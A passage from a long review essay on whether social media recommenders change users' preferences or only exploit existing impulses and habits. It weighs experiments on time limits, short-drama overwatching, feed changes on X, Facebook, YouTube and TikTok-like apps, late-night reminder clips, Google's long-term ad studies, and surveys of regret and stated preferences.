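Demand for limits can't show how long people have been this easy to tempt, and neither can the surveys. Participants reported how much less they would ideally have used their phones over the past three weeks, and both treatments made this ideal reduction smaller. But if a person's use falls from three hours a day to two and a half, and she still wants to spend two, her ideal reduction shrinks from an hour to half an hour. The answers therefore measure how far people's use was from their ideal, and can't show whether that ideal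 changed.

### From 24 minutes to 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use they measured, nearly twice what the limits removed. They connect the two figures with a version of Becker and Murphy's habit stock, in which a share ρ of each three-week period's stock and use carries over to the next, and each extra minute of stock adds λ minutes to daily use. They estimate ρ and λ from the payment's after-effects. People cut their use by 56 minutes in one period, so in the next it should be λρ × 56 minutes lower. It was 19 minutes lower. In the period after that, the reduction should be λ(ρ × 19 + ρ² × 56) minutes, and it was 12. Solving these equations gives a ρ of about 0.30 and a λ of about 1.15.

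The other part comes from the limits, which reduced use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. The model counts this as the direct effect of removing temptation. Lower use would then shrink the habit stock, which would lower use again. In the long run, each minute removed leads to a further reduction of 0.49 minutes, each of those minutes leads to another 0.49, and so on, so the total reduction is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96, times the direct effect. That makes 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of 153 minutes.

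The calculation assumes that habits decay at a constant rate, that use changes linearly with price, and that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's. It also assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes the 31 percent estimate too low, since people could often extend their limits. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger share.

Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown over time as lower use weakened the habit. The equations above imply a reduction of just over 40 minutes a day by the last three weeks, but the effect declined slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people became less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to payments and to self-control tools. Either could be true. But because about half of the 31 percent comes from habit amplifying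 the effect, which did not happen among the people with limits, the directly measured 16 percent is the safer estimate.

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief published in June, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still attribute about a third of social media use to self-control problems made worse by habit. They stress that people differ widely, estimating that self-control problems account for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They also warn that participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic and that short-video feeds have spread widely since. Offering limits without surveys that walk people through setting them, they add, would probably have had less effect.

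The participants were all at least 18, with an average age of 34, and results were similar for those under 30. Evidence on younger people comes from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025), which tested interruptions such as a question that appeared every fifth time a participant opened social media. During school hours, the interruptions halved young people's tendency to use it. The effects were stronger for heavy users and those with less self-control, which suggests that many young users also have impulses they would like to resist.

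In the brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. Both increase the time people spend, but people choosing in advance would reject an addictive feature and keep an engaging one. The distinction also matters legally. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, a case about addictive design.

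### Other explanations for the after-effect

Habit is the most natural explanation for the 19 and 12 minutes, but Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the after-effect could have other causes. People may have learned during the paid weeks that they enjoyed an evening without Facebook, then gradually forgotten it. They may also have let online friendships lapse. Someone who comments less for three weeks will probably get fewer replies and notifications, so she has less to come back to until she starts commenting again. In that case, her account and her friends' behavior would have changed, but she might still respond to any given post or notification as she did before.

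Her use might also have stayed low because the recommender had little new data on her for three weeks and showed her a duller feed until it adjusted. When the bots on YouTube switched from far-right to centrist videos, the sidebar adjusted within about 30 videos, which suggests that this would not take long. A participant still spending over an hour and a half a day on her apps would also give most recommenders plenty of data. An outdated feed might therefore explain some of the 19 minutes, but it is a poor explanation for the 12 that remained more than three weeks after the payment ended. A researcher could check by giving some returning participants a feed that doesn't depend on their history.

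The experiment also can't detect a change that both groups already shared, and nearly everyone in it had probably used these apps for years. Suppose the late-night viewer had taken part after years of recommendations had given her a lasting taste for restoration clips. Three weeks of payments would not have removed that taste. She would have gone back to watching the clips, and the comparison between groups would not have revealed it. The experiment can detect only the part of a person's desire that depends on the past few weeks of use.

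*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments in which people quit. Someone who avoids social media until fourteen, uses it for two years and then stops for three weeks may be quite different from someone who never joined. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that there is no particular reason to expect changes acquired over years to reverse within weeks. If a platform had taught its users a skill, they would still have it a week after losing access, and a researcher comparing them with people who kept using the platform would wrongly conclude that it had taught them nothing.

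### What happens after people quit

Evidence is mixed on whether people who stop using an app completely show a larger after-effect than people who cut their use by 39 percent, although a complete break should weaken the habit more.

In *Drivers of Digital Attention*, Aridor (2022) shut off Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones and tracked what they did during and after the restriction. People who had lost Instagram used it less once they got it back, which fits the habit explanation. Aridor also estimates that inertia, the tendency to keep using what you used before, accounts for a large part of the time people spend on these apps.

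An after-effect can also arise because people have found new apps. The participants who lost YouTube spent more time on apps they had installed during the restriction, and continued to do so after YouTube came back. Someone who finds a podcast app she likes during a month without YouTube may watch less YouTube afterward, even if she would find it as tempting as ever without the new app.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment that paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to stop using the app for four weeks and others to turn off its personalized recommendations for the same period. Afterward, those who had stopped showed no significant change in use, while those who had kept using the app without personalization used it significantly less and thought worse of it.

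A simple model in which habit builds with use and fades without it predicts the opposite order, because the people who watched nothing should have lost more of their habit. Four weeks of dull videos may have taught people to expect little from the app, while those who stayed away remembered the feed they had left. Some may also have left personalization off after the payments ended, so that their lower use reflects a worse selection of videos. An outdated profile seems less likely to be the whole explanation, since both groups had gone four weeks without personalized recommendations.

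Researchers also need records of actual use, because people who have just quit something may underreport how much they have gone back to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants gave up AI chatbots for a time. Two weeks after they were free to resume, they reported significantly less use than a control group. Usage data from the 172 people who shared it also showed less use, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

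Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, found that people who deactivated Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of their emotional state. This small improvement doesn't show that they wanted Facebook less, since a person could feel better without the app and still be as drawn to it as before, or still consider it a worthwhile way to keep in touch with friends.

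### Overwatching without a recommender

Among these studies, only the half of the Douyin experiment that turned off personalization provides much evidence about what the recommender contributes. Allcott and colleagues measured all the time people spent on six apps, including time spent on Snapchat messages from friends and on websites that people had decided to look up. Their 31 percent is an estimate of how much use comes from self-control problems, whatever triggers them, and some of those problems would exist without a recommender.

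*Just One More Clip* (Bao 2025), a study of paid video, shows more clearly how large they can be in that case. It examines a popular drama series of 80 one-minute episodes, made for phones. All viewers get the same episodes in the same order. The first nine are free, and viewers unlock the rest with tokens sold in packages. The smallest package costs $4.99 and covers about seven and a half episodes, while the largest costs $29.99 and covers the whole series. A viewer who buys the smallest package every time she runs out will have paid $49.90 by the end.

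Bao uses these purchases to infer how much viewers planned to watch. Someone who expected to finish the series would save money by buying the largest package, so a viewer who buys the smallest presumably expects to stop soon. By this measure, viewers who bought at least one package intended to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51. The abstract of a later version, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems*, puts the excess at 82.1 percent.

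A viewer could also buy a small package because she doesn't yet know whether she will like the series. To allow for this, Bao (2026), in a presentation of *Just One More Clip*, calculates how viewers' spending would have changed if everyone who bought the smallest package at a given stage had bought the next size up. Between episodes 10 and 20, the larger package would have cost viewers an average of $1.72 more overall because many soon stopped watching, so buying small was sensible. Between episodes 60 and 70, the larger package would have saved them $2.62. Savings appear only between episodes 40 and 70, when viewers made 254 of these small purchases, compared with 1,140 between episodes 10 and 40.

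This is good evidence that some viewers kept underestimating how much more they would watch, even after watching half the series. The 82.1 percent is a less reliable measure of lost self-control, because it probably also includes reasonable caution by people who had just started the series and ended up liking it more than they expected.

Bao explains the overwatching with a model in which temptation covers only the next few minutes. Suppose a minute of the drama is worth 12 cents less to a viewer than whatever else she could be doing, but temptation adds 18.5 cents to each of the next two minutes. With one-minute episodes, she decides to watch two more and then stop. After those two, temptation applies to the next two, so she makes the same decision again. She can watch all 80 episodes this way without ever planning to watch more than two more. If each episode lasted four minutes, temptation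 would cover only half of it. The episode would then seem worth 11 cents less than the alternative (2 × 18.5 − 4 × 12 = −11), and she would not start.

The viewer's impulse in this example stays the same from the first episode to the last. Bao's full model also includes a habit that builds up within a sitting, but short episodes can cause overwatching even without that habit.

Estimates of how long temptation lasts are uncertain. The average was 4.7 minutes in Bao's April 2025 draft, 6.6 minutes in the September 2025 version and 11.2 minutes in the abstract that Marginal Revolution posted. The data on what viewers bought and watched stayed the same, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model accounts for habit, learning and taste. All three averages are longer than a one-minute episode, as the argument about short videos requires.

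Allcott and colleagues can study the same thing more directly. Their experiment randomly determined whether people who reached their limit could extend it immediately or had to wait two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation passes quickly, even a two-minute wait should lead many people to put the phone down. They are analyzing these delays with two other economists.

The platform found Bao's viewers through ads on Facebook and TikTok, so they were not a random sample of the public, and fewer than a quarter paid for anything. But once they started watching, no algorithm chose the next episode to suit them. A fixed series of short episodes, each with a plot twist, still kept many of them watching longer than they had planned. Bao estimates that withdrawing the $4.99 package would leave the average user 46 cents better off and cut the platform's profit per user from $5.32 to $4.01.

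## Experiments that change the feed

To measure a recommender's effect, researchers have to change the feed while keeping the app and its users the same. Several teams have done this, some with a platform's help. Most measured political attitudes, and most compared two groups of users while the groups' feeds still differed. A difference between the groups at that point doesn't by itself show that anyone's preferences changed.

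### X's algorithm, switched on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab showed posts X's algorithm selected, including many from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

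Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the share of each group that viewed Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, unfavorably at the end.

| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to the chronological feed | Assigned to the algorithmic feed |
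|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | 40.2% | 41.0% |

After seven weeks with the algorithm, former chronological users reached almost the same level as people who had used it all along, while regular algorithm users who spent seven weeks without it stayed about where they were. Answers about policy priorities and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump followed a similar pattern. On an index that combines all these questions, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone in the middle of the range past about 5 percent of other people. Switching it off had no detectable effect on the index.

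Neither switch changed people's partisanship or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and toward the other.

### What stays in the follow list

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom people follow. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The algorithm also showed more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organizations. People who were moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one began to follow more conservative activists. Those follows can still affect what people see after they return to the chronological feed, because it shows posts from the accounts they follow.

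To check this, the researchers used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts a participant would see on each of the two tabs. By the end, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had stayed chronological. The algorithm doesn't select posts for that tab, so the difference probably comes from the accounts people followed. The estimate is imprecise because only 599 participants in the whole experiment ran the extension at the end, and the true difference could plausibly be between 2.6 and 15.5 points.

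By the definition used here, a longer follow list is a change in the account. Suppose a man spends the summer on the algorithmic feed, follows ten activists and goes back to the Following tab in September. Any shift in his opinions may last because he still reads the activists every day. If he unfollowed them and his opinions drifted back, the algorithm would have changed which posts he saw but not how he responds to a given set of posts.

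No participant went through that sequence. Each had one assigned feed and was still supposed to be using it when the final survey arrived, so the shift of 0.12 standard deviations doesn't show that the effect would outlast the algorithm. The case for persistence comes from comparing the two rows of the table, which cover different people.

Those groups differed before the experiment began. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people using the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were somewhat older, more often had a college degree and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. But they acknowledge that traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. People who had avoided the algorithm may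 have been unusually sensitive to it. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for some of these people and later switch it off again.

The opinions that changed may also not have been preferences. A person may come to think the Trump investigations were unfair because he has read different things about them, which is a change in belief. Ranking crime or immigration as a top priority is closer to a preference, but it also depends on what he has heard about those issues. Party loyalty, probably the closest thing in the survey to a commitment tied to identity, didn't change. The effects also seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This suggests that the posts mostly gave people more reasons for views they already leaned toward, although the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

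### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

In an earlier and better-known experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a reverse-chronological feed during the 2020 US election campaign (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

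These findings don't conflict with those from X. Both Meta experiments removed something people were already used to, and removing the algorithm on X had no detectable effect on attitudes either. If years of algorithmic feeds had shaped people's opinions and follow lists, three months without the algorithm might leave both largely intact. The null results are equally compatible with the algorithm never having had any effect. They count against the idea that people's politics depend on how the posts they see are currently ranked and would shift back soon after the ranking changed.

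The Meta experiments also changed individual users' feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that this leaves out any effect of ranking on what people choose to post. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated the Italian debate on Twitter and found that giving everyone a chronological feed made audiences less segregated, an effect that an experiment on individuals would miss.

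More selective changes to a feed can affect how people feel about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. Users shown more posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes felt colder toward the other party, and those shown fewer felt warmer.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. One ranking favored posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from a range of credible sources. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect may be small partly because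 the researchers could change only what people saw on desktop computers.

Stray and colleagues call the change sustainable, since a platform could use such rankings indefinitely. That is a reason to adopt the rankings, but the experiment doesn't show that people's feelings would stay warmer without them. Participants took the last survey while the new rankings were still running, and nobody checked whether the gap widened again after the default feed returned.

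### A slanted menu for one sitting

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own version of YouTube, which gave them more control over the recommendations. In each of three experiments, about 2,500 Americans watched or skipped a first video on gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose the next one from four recommendations, and so on for up to five videos. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube's real recommendations, but the researchers adjusted the mix. Two of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one just watched for half the participants, and three did for the other half. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

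Liberals picked 6 percentage points more liberal videos with the slanted menu than with the balanced one, and conservatives picked 12 points fewer. If people had chosen at random, the extra matching video would have shifted their choices by about 12 points. The observed shifts are no larger than one would expect from the menu alone, so they don't require a change in people's response rule.

Their attitudes hardly moved. In one of the three experiments, the slanted menu moved conservatives 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moved moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Nearly all the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect persuasion, since which video moderates saw first did affect their opinions.

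This is good evidence that a mildly slanted set of recommendations doesn't radicalize most people in one sitting. But participants chose at most four videos after the first, so differences of 6 to 12 points amount to less than half a video per person.

A slow process could easily go undetected in such a test. Suppose each video closed one hundredth of the remaining gap between a viewer's taste and its content, as in the mere-exposure model. Five videos would close about 5 percent of the original gap, and 500 would close more than 99 percent. Liu and colleagues make no claim about months of exposure or about small groups of unusually susceptible people. They did test a stronger treatment, in which people watched increasingly extreme videos, and still found no substantial short-term polarization.

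### Turning personalization off

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied a much larger change over a longer period. A TikTok-like platform in India with about 200 million users replaced the personalized feeds of a random 1 percent of them with randomly drawn posts. The experiment ran from February to December 2023, and nobody knew they were taking part. Kalra analyzed the first month for about 230,000 active users who read Hindi, and identified "toxic" posts with software that scores how rude or abusive a text is. Many of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority.

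People with the random feed spent 35 percent less time on the platform. They saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts but shared only 20 percent fewer, and their rate of sharing per toxic post viewed rose by 18 percent. The fifth of users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment accounted for most of this. They saw 49 percent fewer toxic posts and 23 percent fewer posts overall than similar users with the usual feed, but shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they saw. In a later survey, they also reported spending more time on other platforms.

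Kalra concludes that people seek out what they already like, and that what the feed shows them has little influence on what they share. The higher sharing rate fits this conclusion, because someone who likes to forward three angry posts a month to a family group will forward a larger share of the angry posts they see when the feed shows fewer. But people would behave the same way for at least the first month without the old algorithm if it had created their taste for such posts.

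The users who had previously seen the least toxic content are a better test of whether exposure changes people, because the random feed showed them more of it. They saw about 13 toxic posts in the month instead of 10, and shared no more of them than before. Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users, most of them after the random feed had ended, and found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. The survey was large enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more. These results make large, quick changes unlikely, although three extra toxic posts in a month is a small increase in exposure.

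Kalra's model of the results implies that a 1 percent cut in the toxic share of a person's feed lowers the toxic share of what that person forwards by 0.16 percent. In the model, users weigh their own taste against what they think is socially acceptable, which they infer from the feed. The 0.16 percent drop reflects a change in what they think is acceptable. The model assumes their tastes are fixed, so the small drop isn't evidence that tastes can't change.

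Kalra collected the platform's usage data for the later months of the experiment and the three months after the random feed ended, but has left the long-term effects for future work. If former random-feed users kept sharing less after personalization returned, that would be a first sign of a lasting change. However, their personalized feeds would be based on different histories from those of other users, so the two groups would still see different content.

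### A reminder to go to sleep

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people off their phones at night. It asked 28 celebrities to record clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a week, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared, so it added at most one clip to a feed that typically shows a user about 400 videos a day.

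Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others who had the normal ranking. During the campaign, the users with the boost spent 14.75 percent more time on the app late at night and 2.18 percent more overall. Most of them never saw a reminder, because they weren't on the app at that hour or the boost wasn't large enough. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93 percent among those who saw a reminder because of the boost. Users who didn't open the app in those hours behaved alike in both groups.

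The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues argue that the clip gave the recommender new data about its users' tastes. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in celebrities rarely shows her any, so it gets little evidence to correct the estimate. The boost put the clip in her feed anyway. If she watched it with interest, the recommender raised its estimate and showed her more such content, which kept her up later. On this account, the recommender's estimate of her tastes improved, but her tastes did not change.

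Their main evidence is that the mix of videos in people's feeds changed and stayed changed after the boost ended.

| Category | Normal share of the feed | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | −1.1% | −0.9% |
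| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

These changes are small. Games, for instance, went from 3.92 percent of the feed to about 4.07 percent. But the categories that gained most tended to be those that, before the experiment, had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. Luo and colleagues also found no effect on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select. If the clips had made people fonder of the platform in general, they would probably have watched more live streams too.

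The short exposure also supports this explanation, since one clip of less than thirty seconds seems more likely to reveal an existing taste than to form a new one.

Other evidence fits less well. Celebrity entertainment gained less than half as much as games did and then lost more than half of that gain, although one would expect it to gain the most if the recommender had discovered an interest in celebrities. The feed may also have changed because people were staying up later, for whatever reason. The platform considers the time of day when ranking videos, so if it shows more games and anime at 3 a.m., anyone who stays up later will get more of both. Comparing feeds at the same hour of the night would show whether the recommender had changed its estimate of these users' interests.

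Luo and colleagues also expected the recommender to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since its predictions for them should have been least certain. Celebrity content increased most in those users' feeds, by 1.1 to 1.7 percent, compared with about zero for the 20 percent of users who had seen the most. But the differences are not statistically significant, so support for the prediction is weak at best.

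In almost every category, people became more likely to watch the videos they were offered, and this is the hardest finding to interpret. Luo and colleagues tested whether the clips had worked as advertising for celebrities. If so, the increase should have been largest for celebrity-related categories, and it wasn't. They conclude that the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category. But a greater willingness to engage with the platform would produce the same general increase, and they say they can't fully rule it out.

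Habit is the most plausible change of this kind. If the clip, or the better feed that followed it, kept someone up until two for a week, she could be left with a stronger urge to scroll at that hour. The excess in late-night use shrank from 13.8 percent in the campaign week to 3.6 percent in the eighth week after it, as it would if a habit were fading. Luo and colleagues object that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns and wouldn't reshape their feeds across dozens of categories. But a habit of scrolling late at night needn't favor any category, and the recommender would still adjust to what she clicked on. It also wouldn't necessarily raise her use of live streams.

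What the recommender learned could also fade, because its estimates may drift as new data arrive. And since all users share parts of the model, the control group's recommendations may have improved to match. The experiment is fairly good evidence against a newly created taste for celebrities, but much weaker evidence against a habit that grew during the campaign. It also can't show whether users were glad they watched the extra videos. If they would rather have slept, the recommender had found a better way to exploit an impulse they already had.

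### The same menu for everyone afterward

The platform could have settled much of this by extending the experiment. After the campaign, it could have given random samples of both groups accounts with no history or follows, shown them the same list of videos each night regardless of what they clicked on, and kept measuring for two or three months.

As in the tests proposed for the late-night viewer, a gap that faded would point to a habit, and a gap that lasted would point to a changed taste. No gap would point to the recommender or the account. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, we wouldn't need to worry, as in the X experiment, that the groups contained different kinds of people.

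None of the experiments described so far does all of this. In the payment experiment, Allcott and colleagues kept measuring after the treatment ended, but participants went back to personalized feeds on their old accounts. Liu and colleagues controlled the menu, but only during the treatment.

A fixed menu is dull, so some users might go back to their old accounts. Kalra's random feed cut usage time by 35 percent. A milder experiment would let everyone keep their own account and add the same ten videos to every feed each night, then compare how often the two groups watched them. This would be easier to run for months, but the results would be less clear, because a clip may seem more attractive among dull videos than among good ones.

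Google used a similar design for its search advertising. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments in which one group of users saw a changed selection of ads for a period, such as more ads or lower-quality ones, while a control group saw the usual ads. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from the earlier ads' effect on the users.

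They found that people who had seen poor ads became less likely to click on any ad, which they call "ads blindness", and people who had seen good ones became more likely to. The company used these findings to justify halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Showing more ads brings in more clicks at first, but people can also learn to ignore ads as a result, and an ordinary short experiment would miss that effect.

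Users begin to unlearn as soon as both groups see the same ads, so the researchers also used a second design. Each day they showed the changed ads to a new set of users for that day only, and compared them with users who had been seeing those ads for weeks. In the notation used for the late-night viewer, the first design compares R₁(M₀) with R₀(M₀), and the second compares R₁(M₁) with R₀(M₁). A video platform could use both designs, and the second would also detect a taste for something the old menu hardly contained.

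Researchers can arrange identical menus more easily for search ads than for feeds, because the ads depend largely on what a person has just searched for. Even then, a difference in clicks can reflect beliefs as well as tastes. Someone who has learned that the ads are usually irrelevant will click on fewer of them without wanting different products. Low expectations may also explain part of the drop in use after the Douyin experiment. To check, researchers could tell a random half of each group that the new videos have nothing to do with their old feed. If the difference between the treated and control groups were smaller among people who had been told, expectations would explain at least part of the difference among the rest.

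## Asking users what they want and what they endorse

An experiment that gives everyone the same menu can show that a feed changed how people respond, but not whether they approve of the change. If the late-night viewer still watches for eighty minutes on the January menu, her impulses, taste or values may have changed, and researchers have to ask her to find out which.

They could ask how long she would ideally watch, whether she regretted last night's session, and whether she would choose the June feed for the coming month. Suppose that in January she wanted to watch for thirty minutes. The table gives her likely answers in June.

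| What happened since January | Ideal viewing time | Regret after eighty minutes | Would she choose the June feed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The menu became more tempting | Thirty minutes | Often | Probably not |
| Her impulse grew stronger | Thirty minutes | Often | Probably not |
| She came to enjoy the clips more | Perhaps somewhat longer | Sometimes | Probably, perhaps with a limit |
| She came to think the time was well spent | Eighty minutes | Rarely | Yes |

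A user gives the same answers whether the menu became more tempting or her impulse grew, so asking her can't replace the tests with old and new menus. Asking is most useful for finding out whether her values changed.

### Regret after a session

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 Android users for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. People regretted long sessions more, but mainly because they had meant to stop sooner. The gap between the time they had intended to spend and the time they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18.

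Participants reported both the gap and the regret, so someone who felt bad about a session might also have remembered intending a shorter one. But Ahmed and colleagues cite a study of 86,402 app sessions that also found that length mattered little. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit better predicted how they felt about the session.

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used a language model to classify 34,313 smartphone screenshots. Participants regretted unintended use most. Among social media activities, they most regretted viewing comments and algorithmically recommended content. This is some evidence that recommendations lead people into sessions they would rather have skipped, though people may also turn to recommended content when they are already bored or avoiding work.

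Regret also depends on what else a person could have been doing. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, regret was higher at night and after people had been using productivity apps. If the late-night viewer stopped regretting her sessions, she might have changed her mind about the clips, or she might have been on holiday and not had to get up early. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare nights when watching meant giving up similar things.

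### What Twitter users said about their tweets

The main study comparing an engagement ranking with users' stated wishes is an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten newest from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

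Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform. So it increased use while showing people political tweets they wanted less than the chronological ones.

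Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because users had turned down tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When asked, then, people endorse some of their appetite for divisive content, so a recommender that supplies it is not necessarily exploiting an impulse they would disown.

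The audit can't show where that appetite came from. If years of using Twitter had given people a taste for attacks on the other party, they would have told the researchers they wanted more of those attacks. The algorithm may also have influenced which accounts people followed, as it did in the later experiment on X, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds.

### Asking about the whole feed

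People may judge a whole feed differently from the individual tweets in it, and several later studies have asked users what they want more broadly. For example, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that surveys users about their values, ranks tweets by those values, and shows them the result next to Twitter's engagement-based ranking.

How researchers ask users what they want seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who had described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed 48 percent of the time and preferred the baseline 29 percent of the time. Those who had filled in a structured form preferred their feed 33 percent of the time and the baseline 28 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The form may have failed to capture what people wanted, or the interview may have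 helped them work it out.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They asked participants to build a news feed for an invented person, partly to reduce the pressure to look good. These feeds contained better sources than an engagement-maximizing feed, and participants found them more satisfying. But people may choose more wholesome news for someone else than they would for themselves. We also can't tell from this study how common the gap is between the news people say they want and the news they engage with, because Kim and colleagues excluded four volunteers who didn't have one.

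Another approach is to let people choose the algorithm. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tests whether this makes consumers better off. Schleef elicited participants' preferences before giving them choices with personalized recommendations, so the recommendations could not have shaped the preferences used to judge them. When the algorithm optimized only for the participant's benefit, people chose options with higher expected value.

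### What a gap can and cannot show

A gap between what people use and what they say they want suggests a current conflict between their impulses and their values, as we would expect if a recommender were exploiting an impulse. It also counts against the idea that the feed has brought their values fully into line with its content, since they would then have little to complain about. But like the demand for time limits, the gap doesn't show whether the impulse was already this strong or has grown.

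Gaps can also mislead because people may overstate how much they want accurate news, which is more respectable to ask for than gossip. And platforms usually know little about what users say they want. TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, for instance, but Kaplan and colleagues point out that users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find it.

If there is no gap between what a user says she wants and what she does, the feed may be giving her what she always wanted, or she may have changed what she wants to match her behavior.

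### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender can't distinguish welcome changes in users' preferences from unwelcome ones without information about what users think of their own preferences. They criticize the penalty that Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues tested in simulation for comparing a user's preferences with a baseline without accounting for whether she is glad they changed.

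People can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, as with a guilty pleasure. They can also have wishes about their future tastes. Someone who dislikes mushrooms might want to enjoy them, and a recommender that brought this about would be doing that person a favor. Most people approve of changes in their preferences that come from their own learning and experience, but object if someone else changes their preferences without permission.

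Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This would require predicting how a particular video will affect a particular person's tastes, which none of the methods described so far can do reliably. Their more practical suggestion is that the recommender could show a user what it has inferred about her, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her correct it.

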